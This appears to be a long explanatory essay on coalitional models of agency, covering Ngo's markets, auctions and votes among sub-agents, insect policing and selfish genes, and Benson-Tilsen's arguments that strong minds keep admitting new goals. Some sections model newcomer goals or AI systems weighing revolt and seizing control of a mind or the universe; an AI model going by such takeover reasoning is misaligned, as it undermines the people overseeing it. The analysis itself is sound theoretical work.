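For beliefs, Ngo proposes a prediction market, in which sub-agents trade shares that pay £1 if some event happens. If a share in rain costs 50p, a sub-agent that puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent expects to make 20p on each share it buys, and its purchases push the price up. Sub-agents can also profit from contradictory prices. If rain shares sell for 60p and dry-weather shares for 50p, a sub-agent can sell one of each for £1.10, pay out £1 whatever the weather, and keep 10p. Sub-agents that predict badly lose money, and so lose influence on the price.

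This works best when the traders care only about money. A sub-agent that hates getting wet might willingly overpay for rain shares to raise the forecast chance of rain and keep the whole person at home.

Ngo thinks actions need a different mechanism from predictions. Someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed has to control all the parts. Someone planning a holiday, for example, has to book both the train and the hotel. If the mind adopted the plan with the highest claimed value, every sub-agent would exaggerate. Ngo suggests an auction in which sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a plan and then receive the reward it earns. This discourages exaggeration, because a sub-agent that bids 10 for a plan that earns 8 loses 2. He adapts the idea from a framework called BRIA and describes his use of it as a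 hunch.

Disagreements about values are harder to settle than disagreements about tomorrow's weather, because no later event will show whether, for example, family matters more than exercise. Ngo therefore favours a vote, using a rule from Newberry and Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament. Under this rule, called random-ballot voting, each voter's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes.

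Suppose three sub-agents are deciding how a woman should spend her Saturday. The table gives each one's share of the votes and its utility for each option.

| | Votes | Work on novel | Visit the zoo | Go running | Write a story with the children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Mother | 40% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Runner | 20% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If each votes for its favourite, the novelist and the mother both expect 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the runner expects 2. If the novelist and the mother both switch to the story, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and each of them expects 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. The runner still expects 2. The rule encourages such deals, which Ngo considers an advantage because pairs that compromise can later form larger coalitions.

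But each member can gain by secretly breaking the deal. If the mother votes for the story while the novelist votes for the novel, the novelist expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.8. The mother has the same incentive, and if both break the deal, each expects only 4 again. Under this rule, a member's best private choice is always to vote for its favourite. This makes the ballot incentive-compatible but undermines every compromise, so the members again need a way to hold each other to their promises. Another weakness, which Ngo mentions, is that members have a reason to start from extreme positions so that the others will offer them more to compromise.

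Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that his two approaches converge. He expects that expected-utility maximisers bargaining under ideal conditions over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. One could then treat the market's prices as the group's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals.

Nobody has proved this, and Ngo calls the work tentative. He cites Critch's rule for betting influence, which supports using a market but isn't incentive-compatible. The ballot fits the hypothesis less well because it is a weighted version of "random dictator", and modeling the polluting countries as one agent failed under that rule. Compromises might make such a group more predictable, but only if the members keep them.

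### Promises between past and future selves

Agreements within a mind also have to last as the mind changes. *Coalitional agency* admits that nothing outside the mind would make them binding. A later self may be under great pressure to break an earlier self's commitment, especially if it was a serious mistake.

Some decision theorists argue that it can be rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit you, because others will only deal with someone whose reliability they can predict. Ngo doesn't think this argument applies to a person's earlier and later selves, since the earlier self is usually not clever enough to predict the later one. For example, a ten-year-old who gives up sweets to save for a horse can't tell whether she will still buy the horse at thirty.

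Ngo appeals to symmetry instead. If I break my past self's commitments, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? All the selves would benefit if they could trust one another, and he suggests keeping commitments may be a Schelling point, a solution people settle on without discussion because it stands out. He presents this as an idea to investigate.

The argument depends on whether this year's self, by keeping her promise, makes next year's self more likely to keep hers. Suppose each year's self pays £10 to honour last year's promise and gains £30 if next year's self honours hers. She comes out ahead by keeping the promise only if doing so raises the chance that next year's self will keep hers by more than 33⅓ percentage points. If next year's self would make the same choice either way, this year's self loses £10 by keeping the promise.

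Symmetry also doesn't determine which promises to keep. A self could honour every promise, or only those that don't rest on a serious mistake, and in either case be willing for her successors to follow the same rule. But the second rule lets the later self decide what counts as a mistake. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later concludes that souls don't exist. His later self decides what he still owes the earlier one, and might drop the goal or replace it with a similar one, such as avoiding torture while alive.

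Ngo finds some support in updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its present circumstances. He summarises its main advice as "respect your past selves". This is close to Garrabrant's reason for keeping the agreement about Atlanta, and it has the same difficulty, because it also covers past selves who never existed. Ngo adds that old wishes are often easy to fulfil, since the later self is cleverer and has more resources. For example, an adult can spend a weekend building the treehouse she wanted as a child. But this gives no reason to fulfil wishes that would take a lot of time or resources.

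### Whether the members would pick a leader

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agency, doubts that a coalition of bargaining sub-agents would last. A group that bargains by Nash's rule doesn't behave as an expected-utility maximiser, and he thinks its members might choose a leader at random instead. The group would then have the leader's utility function, and its members would have no reason to keep bargaining.

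Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is far from Pareto-optimal. He agreed that coalitions are unstable, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but added that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't.

The amount wasted by choosing a leader at random depends on what the members want. If Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they get, tossing a coin for all ten cakes gives each an expected utility of ½ × √10, or about 1.6. Sharing them equally gives each √5, or about 2.2, so both would reject the coin toss. But if their utility is simply the number of cakes, both methods give each of them 5. A coin toss may be the best deal available to Wei Dai's two AI systems, which each need most of the universe.

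Ngo's own ballot also picks a leader at random, but separately for each decision. If the cakes arrive one at a time and Alice and Bob draw lots for each, both will probably end up with about five. This wastes much less than a single draw for everything.

Still, Ngo's reply doesn't rule out a collapse into a single maximiser, because the members could build one that gives their utilities equal weight instead of choosing one of themselves. With the square-root utilities, it would divide the cakes equally, and no other division would be better for both. Ngo's original objection about the cakes is better. He argued that real bargainers may lie and can't foresee every situation.

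Ngo's claim about dictatorships relies on competition. A badly run country can lose to its neighbours, but a mind without rivals might serve one goal indefinitely. He doesn't give evidence for the claim, and one reader replied that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most human work. The evidence from biology is better, because animals have lived in competing groups for millions of years.

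### When a colony acts as one agent

Biologists sometimes call an insect colony a superorganism, as if it were a single animal. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when this is justified. They asked whether natural selection changes the group as if it were an agent trying to reproduce as much as possible.

The obstacle is that selection also acts within groups. Following a theorem by George Price, the expected change in how common a gene is has two parts:

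change = cov(group's success, gene's frequency in group) + average within groups of cov(individual's success, individual's gene).

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose there are two colonies of four insects each, in which some members help the others but leave themselves worse off, and offspring resemble their parents.

| | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Colony average |
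|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony A | 3 of 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Colony B | 1 of 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The colony with more helpers does much better, which raises the helpers' share of the population by 7.5 percentage points. But within each colony the helpers do worse than the others, which lowers their share by the same amount, so helpers remain half of the population. If something made all the members of a colony equally successful, with 1.3 offspring each in A and 0.7 in B, the share of helpers would rise to 57.5 per cent.

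Gardner and Grafen test six links between selection and optimisation. One is that if every group is already doing as well as possible, no new gene should be able to spread. All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members, whose interests coincide. If the members differ but can't gain any reproductive advantage over one another, four of the six hold. The group may then get stuck below its best, because an improvement might require several gene variants to occur in the same group, which isn't guaranteed. If the members differ and can compete, none of the links holds.

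Gardner and Grafen don't expect any real species to eliminate internal competition. They think it is reasonable to treat a group as one agent if the remaining competition is negligible, as it is for most traits of a honeybee colony, but they say it isn't negligible in most species. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the conditions and argues that the links can be understood in two ways, with different implications. Twyman and Gardner (2026) point out that the 2009 model treats group members as interchangeable, whereas biologists first used the word "superorganism" for colonies divided into queens and workers.

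### How insects police one another

Worker bees and wasps can usually lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she has something to gain by laying, but the colony loses her work. In many species, the queen or other workers eat the eggs that workers lay.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten species: nine wasps and the honeybee. They measured how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's, and how many workers had active ovaries. These are five of the ten species.

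| | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Egg-laying workers, with queen | Egg-laying workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| *Vespula vulgaris* (common wasp) | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| *Vespa crabro* (hornet) | 98.0% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* (wasp) | 87.5% | 0.62 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Polistes chinensis* (wasp) | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32.0% | 26.0% |

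Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing, with a correlation of −0.94 across the ten species. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs where they were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if family ties were the main reason for their restraint. Closer family ties went with fewer egg-laying workers only in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops.

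Ten species is a small sample, and much of the variation in policing comes from *Polistes chinensis*. But the pattern also appears, more loosely, among the other nine, and the queenless colonies show what happens when enforcement ends. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, also calculate how many workers should lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If *r* is the relatedness among workers, the share is

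(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

which is 14 per cent for *r* = 0.75 and 54 per cent for the honeybee's 0.3. Queenless honeybees come reasonably close to this, but with a queen fewer than one worker in a thousand lays.

Honeybee workers who eat other workers' eggs have their own reason to do it. A queen mates with about ten males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only about 0.15 to another worker's sons. She therefore benefits when the queen's sons replace other workers' sons, whether or not this helps the colony. Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because workers in some species police each other's eggs even though the queen mates only once.

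Policing also has its limits. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them. In most bees with many workers per colony, the adults control how much food each larva gets, and so which larvae become queens. But in the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, and the adults can't control which they become. Up to 20 per cent of the larvae develop into queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus.

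### The parliament of genes

An animal's genes usually all benefit from its survival, but some genes spread at the expense of the rest. For example, a gene on the X chromosome of a male fly may kill sperm that carry a Y, so that he has mostly daughters and passes on more copies of the gene. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the other genes, which are far more numerous, act as a "parliament" that suppresses such genes.

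Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations. They found that a gene that suppresses a cheat spreads if suppression reduces the animal's number of offspring by less than the cheat does. If suppression reduces it by 1 per cent, the suppressor will spread against a cheat that reduces it by 10 per cent, but not against one that reduces it by half a per cent. Selection also tends to favour stronger cheats over weaker ones, so cheats tend to become harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

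The outcome depends on how many genes would benefit from the cheating. If this group makes up a fraction θ of the genome, and cheats and suppressors are equally likely to arise at any given gene, the average distortion over time is about

*k* × θ / (1 − θ),

where *k* is the distortion that an unsuppressed cheat causes. Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of a woman's genes would benefit from a bias towards daughters, which gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent of *k*. A larger genome doesn't change this, because it produces more cheats and more suppressors in the same proportion.

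Studies of fruit flies support the general picture. Crosses between species can separate cheats from their suppressors, producing strongly biased sex ratios that neither species shows on its own. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of one species and found widespread suppressors of a sperm-killing group of genes. But enforcement isn't always complete. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some selfish genes have persisted at stable levels, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. Scott and West claim only that serious distortion is uncommon, and their model leaves out selfish genes that spread without changing the animal's traits, including the sperm-killers that Chang and colleagues studied.

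### What carries over to minds

These cases show that a group can enforce cooperation without an outside court or a ruler, as long as the enforcers benefit from enforcing it. The same could be true of a mind. If the novelist breaks her deal with the mother, the runner may have no reason to intervene, but would if the novelist began to take everyone's Saturdays.

Biology also suggests that a group needs enforcement before it can count as an agent. Gardner and Grafen argue that a colony counts as an agent only once policing has suppressed the competition within it, so the colony's goals can't explain why policing evolved. Similarly, someone who explains a mind's unity by an agreement among its parts can't assume that the whole mind already wants the agreement kept, so the parts must have had their own reasons to enforce it.

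Honeybees also show that a coalition can behave like a single maximiser while its members still have separate interests. A honeybee colony usually looks like one animal, but its workers keep functional ovaries, and more than a third of them lay eggs once the queen is gone. This makes honeybees a possible exception to Wyeth's view that members of a close-knit coalition turn into parts of a machine, as in the Portuguese man o' war, a colony that people mistake for a jellyfish.

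The comparison is weaker in other respects. Genes in the same body mostly succeed or fail together, so most of them benefit from suppressing the same things, but a mind's goals may have no such common interest. Policing also evolved through selection over many generations and colonies, whereas the goals in one mind may get only one attempt at an agreement.

Sub-agents with foresight might also be harder to restrain than genes. In Scott and West's model, cheats become stronger until suppressing them is worthwhile, because genes lack foresight. The sub-agents Ngo imagines are aware of their situation, so they could stop just below that point. If restraining each cheat uses 1 per cent of a mind's resources, fifty sub-agents could each take 0.9 per cent of whatever remained, and together they would take more than a third.

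Insect colonies become more like single agents when their members can't get ahead of one another, but in Ngo's markets and auctions, sub-agents that predict well gain influence at the expense of those that don't. Gardner and Grafen's result is about natural selection, so it doesn't prove that such a mind would break up. But sub-agents that are losing influence may want to leave the market while they still have the power to, and they would need a reason to stay.

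## The argument that a strong mind keeps admitting new goals

A coalition can enforce its agreements perfectly and still never admit new members. Benson-Tilsen's essay collects four arguments that a strong mind, meaning one that can find its way in many different domains, must keep admitting them. Each argument after the first is meant to supply something the previous one left out.

### A mind without a dictator

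The first version compares a fixed goal to a totalitarian ruler:

1. A strong mind has to be creative, which means that it keeps taking in understanding it didn't have before.
2. A dictator within the mind, who stopped creative processes from running freely, would prevent this.
3. Therefore no dictator rules a strong mind.
4. A fixed, definite goal would be such a dictator.
5. Therefore a strong mind has no fixed, definite goal.

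The problem is in step 4, because a fixed goal only determines what the mind's thinking is for, whereas the dictator in step 2 interferes with how it thinks. A health minister who cares only about eradicating malaria can fund a hundred laboratories and let them try whatever they like. She would have a reason to censor them only if research tended to give the scientists aims that threatened hers. The argument therefore needs the missing premise that new understanding comes with new goals.

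### What Deutsch and Popper claim

The first version resembles the views of David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) contrasts chess programs with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He thinks every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI, in his view, must also be able to look for a better goal. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose the most interesting move over the winning one, invent a new game, or refuse to play.

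His reason comes from Popper's theory of knowledge, in which people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Most guesses are wrong at first, and adjusting probabilities only helps people choose among guesses that someone has already made. Popper held that no criterion of truth can tell us in advance which ideas will survive. Deutsch adds that the search has no predetermined objective either, because "Objectives are ideas like any others" and thinkers create and improve them as they go. But the lack of a criterion of truth doesn't imply the lack of a predetermined objective. The health minister, for example, knows exactly what she wants from a theory of malaria, even though she has no sure test for which theory is true.

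Deutsch also argues from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had brains capable of innovation but hardly innovated. He thinks their cultures trained children so thoroughly that the adults couldn't consider doing anything new. He concludes that the more we force a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. This is weak evidence for the first version. Deutsch infers much of this oppression from the lack of innovation, so the case can't independently confirm that oppression prevents innovation. A culture that punishes all new behaviour is also quite different from a mind with a single aim, which may badly want new methods for achieving it.

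In an earlier essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argues more strongly that a program whose thinking could never violate predetermined constraints would lack creativity altogether. He has since put the point in terms of motives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that a future model would give convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch responded that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

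Even so, Deutsch claims less than the argument Benson-Tilsen reconstructs. He writes about one person who revises her objectives, not about sub-agents who bargain over them. He also requires only that she be free to consider any idea, including giving up her present objective. A doctor who asked herself every New Year whether to leave medicine, and always decided to stay, would meet that requirement even though her goal never changed.

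Deutsch's view conflicts with the picture of a mind as a coalition. He thinks criticism can eliminate an objective just as it can eliminate a bad theory, whereas a Leviathan's contract lets the sub-agents keep pursuing their existing goals. A mind that guaranteed each of its goals a permanent share of control would protect them from the criticism that Deutsch thinks all progress depends on.

Popper made the political half of the argument, but about societies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted the citizens and institutions of an "open society" to share the critical spirit of science, and expected this to help both politics and the sciences. *Situational logic in The Poverty of Historicism* (2010) quotes the philosopher Alan Donagan, who credited Popper with an "institutional theory of progress". The members of Popper's society are people, who have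 their own aims whatever they learn, so a dictator has reason to fear them. To apply this to a mind, we need a reason to think that new ideas come with aims too.

### New understanding that brings new goals

The second version states the missing premise openly:

1. A strong mind has to be creative.
2. A mind can be creative only by taking in new agency, so that something in it begins to pursue new goals.
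3. A mind with a fixed goal takes in no new agency.
4. Therefore a strong mind has no fixed goal.

This argument is valid, so it succeeds if its premises are true. The second premise is a strong claim, and Benson-Tilsen had examined it a year earlier in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), which gives several reasons to believe it.

One is that anyone who relies on knowledge without sharing it has to take something on trust. Suppose a farmer can't interpret soil tests and asks a chemist what to spread on his field. If several products would work, the chemist can recommend his own favorite without the farmer noticing. Similarly, a part of the mind that understands something can steer the parts that merely use its results. Those parts could check its work, as a student can rederive Kirchhoff's laws by observing electric circuits. But checking takes a lot of work, and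 spot checks may still leave the expert part some room to choose.

Understanding also has no effect until a mind uses it. Simulating a coffee cup doesn't enable a computer to pick one up or discuss it. If new understanding arrives faster than the existing agent can absorb it, some other agent has to apply it. This is common among humans, who learn most of what they know from other people. It could also happen when someone uses a computer to search for a solution to a very hard problem. The more new understanding the search requires, the more likely it is to find a program that can keep discovering things. Benson-Tilsen expects such a program to be a mind with goals.

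Benson-Tilsen also points out that we express our goals in the concepts we have. Suppose a warden has promised to protect all the fish in a bay, and believes that dolphins are fish. When she learns that they are mammals, she has to decide whether her promise still covers them. He isn't sure that this kind of discovery forces a change of goal. The warden could choose to use the new biology only where its implications are clear in her old terms, for example in keeping the water clean.

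These are good reasons to expect new understanding to bring new goals fairly often, but the second premise is that a mind can't be creative in any other way. The same essay describes an exception, in which a person has an idea, works it into her own thinking, and remains roughly the same agent. This fits awkwardly with the essay's conclusion that a mind's values shift when it completely integrates new understanding. If the mind hardly integrates it, the essay argues, the understanding comes with a second agent that conflicts with the first. The other two versions of the argument are about what the existing goals would do with such an agent.

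### Why the existing goals would want newcomers

If new understanding does bring rivals, the goals that already control the mind have a reason to avoid it. The third version tries to show that they would seek it anyway:

1. A growing mind already pursues some collection of goals.
2. It could pursue each of them better if it understood more, so pursuing any goal includes pursuing understanding.
3. Therefore the mind as a whole pursues understanding.
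4. Therefore it takes in new agency and has no fixed goal.

This gives otherwise unrelated goals a shared interest. A woman's goals of writing a historical novel and running a marathon compete for her Saturdays, but she would do better at both if she understood how to learn from her mistakes. Benson-Tilsen adds that part of having some goals may be wanting to understand them better. A man who wants to be a good father starts with only a partial idea of what that means, and part of what he wants is to learn the rest.

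Step 4 still relies on the second version's claim that understanding brings new agency. Even if that is true, the argument includes only the benefits of understanding. If new goals must be given a say in what the mind does, the existing goals lose some control, and that loss could outweigh what they gain. Similarly, a company that needs a chemist would not give away most of its shares to hire one. Ambitious goals, which have the most use for understanding, may also have the most use for control.

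### A deal with each newcomer

The fourth version describes terms on which the existing goals might accept this loss:

1. The existing goals make each newcomer an offer. It will apply its understanding for their benefit, and they will apply theirs for its benefit. It will join them in making the same offer to later newcomers. If it tries to take over the mind, they will destroy it and all its descendants.
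2. The existing goals together are stronger than any one newcomer.
3. Therefore each newcomer does best to accept.
4. If no goal may conquer the mind and the coalition keeps adding members, its goals keep multiplying and it has no fixed goal.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a weaker party may still prefer to fight. Suppose, for example, that a coalition can achieve 100 by itself and 150 with a newcomer's understanding. If the newcomer receives a share *s* of the total, the coalition keeps 150 × (1 − *s*), which is more than 100 only if *s* is below one third.

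Suppose also that the newcomer would have a chance *p* of seizing everything in a revolt, and would get nothing if the revolt failed. A revolt is then worth 150 × *p* to it, and the deal is worth 150 × *s*. The newcomer prefers the deal only if *s* is at least *p*. Both sides can therefore gain only if *p* is below one third.

| Newcomer's chance of seizing everything | Least it will accept | Most the coalition can keep | Does the coalition gain? |
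|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 148.5 | yes |
| 20% | 30 | 120 | yes |
| 33⅓% | 50 | 100 | no |
| 40% | 60 | 90 | no |

In the last row, the coalition would win a fight 60 per cent of the time. It is stronger than the newcomer, as step 2 requires, but it would still do better to keep the newcomer out.

The limit depends on what the newcomer knows. If its understanding would raise the total only to 110, the coalition can offer it at most a one-eleventh share. If it would raise the total to 400, the coalition can offer up to three quarters, and so can admit a much more dangerous partner. But a newcomer that understands that much may also have a better chance of taking over.

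The threat of destruction makes agreement easier. Suppose a failed revolt would leave the newcomer 50 worse off than having nothing, because it also cares about its descendants. A revolt is then worth 150 × *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*), and a deal is possible whenever *p* is below one half. The newcomer's attitude to risk matters too. If its utility is the square root of what it gets, it prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average payoff. In the original example, without the extra punishment, it will then accept any share of at least *p*², and a deal is possible up to a *p* of about 58 per cent. But one of Wei Dai's AI systems, which needs at least 60 per cent of the universe to get anything it wants, would gain nothing from a share below one third, so it would revolt however poor its chances were.

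The first row of the table shows a different problem, since a newcomer with almost no chance of taking over may have to accept almost nothing. It might hold out for more by refusing to use its understanding. If it had no chance in a revolt and failing to agree left each side with what it could achieve alone, Nash's rule would split the gain of 50 from cooperating equally and give the newcomer 25, or a sixth of the total. But it can't hold out if the coalition can force it to work. The better the existing goals are at enforcing the contract, the less they may have to concede.

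Step 4 also assumes that the coalition will go on making such deals. Suppose each newcomer raises the total by half and takes a quarter of the new total, so that everyone else's share shrinks by a quarter. After ten newcomers, the founders have less than 6 per cent of the total, but because the total has grown, they receive about 325 instead of 100. They are better off even though the mind now mostly pursues other goals, as the argument predicts. But if an eleventh newcomer would raise the total by only a fifth and still demands a quarter, the founders would lose a tenth of what they have by admitting it, so they would rather refuse.

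### The four versions combined

Benson-Tilsen's combined version has twelve steps, and deals directly with the possibility that some members will want to stop. In a shorter form, it runs:

1. A mind begins with several goals, and it could pursue each of them better with new understanding.
2. Most of these goals are hard to satisfy. Either they are so ambitious that they need a great deal of strength, or they include a wish to keep reinterpreting themselves as understanding grows.
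3. New understanding first appears as something separate from the existing goals, which they then learn to use.
4. New understanding of this kind comes with new goals.
5. The old and new goals agree to lend each other their understanding.
6. Any group that controlled the whole mind could keep newcomers out, and it would want to once they cost it more than they brought.
7. This would harm the other goals, which still need new understanding.
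8. Therefore most of the goals need to stop any one of them from taking control, and the mind keeps admitting new goals as long as they succeed.

The third step uses an idea from Benson-Tilsen's *Endo-, dia-, para-, and ecto-systemic novelty* (2023). He calls novelty "ectosystemic" if a mind adds it on without integrating it. If a mind were like a language, most ordinary learning would be like gaining a new word, while ectosystemic novelty would be like meeting speakers of a foreign language. This step explains why the existing goals would have to deal with the new understanding as a partner, at least at first.

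This is a better argument than any of the four alone. In the first version, the claim that a strong mind can't have a dictator had no support. Here, the members have their own reasons to prevent one, just as worker bees do when they eat each other's eggs. But the argument only guards against a small group excluding newcomers whom the rest still need. If most members come to think that newcomers do more harm than good, they can agree to stop admitting them without any dictator. The argument therefore works only if newcomers remain a net benefit to most members indefinitely, and nothing in the eight steps establishes that.

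### Five different conclusions

People draw different conclusions from these arguments. Benson-Tilsen lists five claims about the cosmopolitan Leviathan: that it is a desirable design for a strong mind, that such minds naturally take this form, that it is useful for almost any goal, that it is stable under reflection, and that it is necessary. Some also conclude that a strong AI would keep humans around as partners, which he denies.

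Showing that the design is desirable requires a moral argument, and Deutsch offers one. He compares building an AGI that can't help playing chess to raising a child to lack the mental capacity to choose his own path in life. Someone could accept this argument and still expect most strong minds to have fixed goals, just as someone can favour democracy and still expect dictatorships to be common.

Whether strong minds naturally take this form depends on how they arise, whether through evolution or a designer's search, so observation would help answer the question. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, one reader argues that a very general pressure favours specialisation and trade. The reader suggests that enlarging a single mind usually stops being efficient, for the same reason that large organisms consist of many cells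 and a laptop runs many software packages instead of one enormous program. Connections between distant parts also use resources, which favours keeping related work together. This supports the idea that capable systems have specialised parts. But parts can be specialised without having goals, as a laptop's software packages are, so the argument doesn't show that a mind's parts have goals, let alone that the mind keeps admitting new ones.

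The third and fourth versions mainly support the claim about usefulness. Philosophers call something instrumentally convergent if agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue it, as most travellers want money wherever they are going. To establish that open coalitions are instrumentally convergent, one would have to show that the benefits of admitting newcomers outweigh the drawbacks for a wide range of goals, not only in one favourable example. Even then, a particular mind might not become an open coalition, because it didn't notice the advantage or because its sub-agents couldn't trust each other.

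An arrangement is stable under reflection if a mind that could examine and rebuild itself would choose to keep it. Benson-Tilsen's post argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and he thinks this source will change the mind deeply, including parts that an observer would have taken for its permanent structure. Because strong goals act on everything in the mind, nothing will last unless something actively preserves it. One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find repeatedly rebuilding itself from the ground up worthwhile. If Benson-Tilsen is right, though, open coalitions face the same instability as fixed goals. The members might agree in their contract to always welcome newcomers, and later rewrite it when newcomers stop being useful.

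The strongest claim is the claim of necessity, that a mind can be strong only as an open coalition. The first two versions are worded as if they proved it. Examples of successful open coalitions can't prove it, however many there are, but a single counterexample would refute it. One would be a mind that learned everything it needed, as the company's founders learned chemistry from a textbook, and still wanted only what it had wanted at the start.

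## The unstated premises and the dilemma they create

The argument for open coalitions treats goals as if they could study, bargain and punish traitors. It also assumes that a mind can't gain new understanding without gaining new goals. In *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme*, Benson-Tilsen identifies both premises and argues that together they create a dilemma. The existing goals have little reason to share control with a newcomer that is very much like an agent, and they can't make a deal with one that is hardly like an agent.

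### Goals treated as little people

Benson-Tilsen objects that the argument treats goals as "homunculi", or little people, with most of the abilities of a complete agent. Thirst, for example, is a goal in the sense that it makes a man look for water until he has drunk some, but nobody could make a contract with it. It can't promise to leave him alone until lunchtime in return for two glasses then, and it won't make him study chemistry, even if chemistry would help him purify water. The table groups the abilities he says the argument takes for granted and shows where the eight-step version fails without each.

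| Ability | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Making offers and threats, and judging those of others | Old and new goals can't agree to lend each other their understanding (step 5) |
| Keeping agreements and enforcing them | Nothing stops one group from taking control and shutting newcomers out (step 8) |
| Strategic awareness, such as knowing that more understanding would help | The goals don't look for understanding (step 1), and don't mind if a takeover cuts off the supply (step 7) |
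| Separateness from the other goals | No goal can take control away from another (step 6) |
| Using knowledge that another goal holds | A newcomer's understanding is of no use to the rest (steps 3 and 5) |
| Staying pointed at the world as concepts change | The goal is soon satisfied and stops wanting more understanding (step 2) |

Enforcement may be the most demanding of these. Goals that guard against each other are rivals, and a rival can always respond by becoming more capable in general. Benson-Tilsen infers that a goal would have to be good at almost everything to compete. He allows that the coalition as a whole might have this ability even if no single member does. But then the members can't rely on it when they first reach an agreement, because the coalition doesn't exist yet.

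It is also unclear how separate the goals in a mind are. The woman who wants to write a novel and run a marathon plans both with the same memory and sense of how long things take, so neither goal has its own planning ability that the other could take over. Benson-Tilsen uses "joined at the flesh" to describe goals that share mental work in this way.

The last ability in the table needs explaining. Suppose a gardener wants healthy plants and judges their health by how green the leaves are. If green leaves are all he wants, he can paint them and stop learning about plants. The argument requires goals that can't be satisfied this way, so the gardener has to want whatever plant health turns out to be, including things he has no words for yet. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that every goal has to be like this. One can apparently define some mathematical structures once and for all, and a mind with a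 detailed enough picture of the world might pursue a goal stated in terms of that picture without ever revising it. A mind with such a goal would eventually stop needing newcomers.

### Ngo's defence of the assumption

Ngo openly treats goals as sub-agents that are aware of their situation, and *Coalitional agency* gives two reasons for doing so: people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without supposing that the parts have such awareness, and patterns seen in one type of agent often recur in other types and at other scales.

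The argument for open coalitions needs goals that can make promises, which takes more than the ability to learn from experience. Suppose a woman is trying to drink less but keeps finding good reasons to walk home past the pub. An ordinary habit would produce this behaviour without any part of her planning the route or knowing about a conflict. Walks past the pub used to end with a drink, so she came to prefer them. Ngo has argued elsewhere that any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win conflicts with other goals, because those goals are often its biggest obstacle. This may well be true of the habit, but the habit can learn to get round her resolution without being able to promise it anything.

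The appeal to other scales is weaker. States can negotiate because they consist of people who can negotiate, but the dispute is about whether the parts of a mind can. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit requires a theory to treat wholes and parts as the same type of object. This doesn't settle the dispute, because actual minds may not fit such a theory.

Ngo admits that his assumption becomes less plausible for lower-level parts. He has described a sub-agent whose only job is to pick up a cup. It plans about a second ahead, and we could give it a utility of 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. Although it maximises this utility, it has nothing to negotiate about.

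Ngo's own theory can survive this admission, because it needs only a few large parts to bargain, such as those corresponding to whole worldviews. These parts bargain with a further goal of making the agent's goals more systematic, and the outcome determines how they change. The admission is a bigger problem for the enthymeme, which is about newcomers. New understanding often arrives in small pieces, as when someone learns a theorem or how to solder. If these pieces bring goals at all, the goals are probably minor ones, for which Ngo's assumption is least plausible. If only whole new worldviews arrive as agents, then most of the time when the mind learns something, its existing goals will have no newcomer to negotiate with.

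### If the newcomers are agents

The other unstated premise is that new understanding always or nearly always brings new goals. Benson-Tilsen grants it and asks what form the new goals take: "Either the novel values are in the form of an agent, or not." He finds the argument doubtful in both cases.

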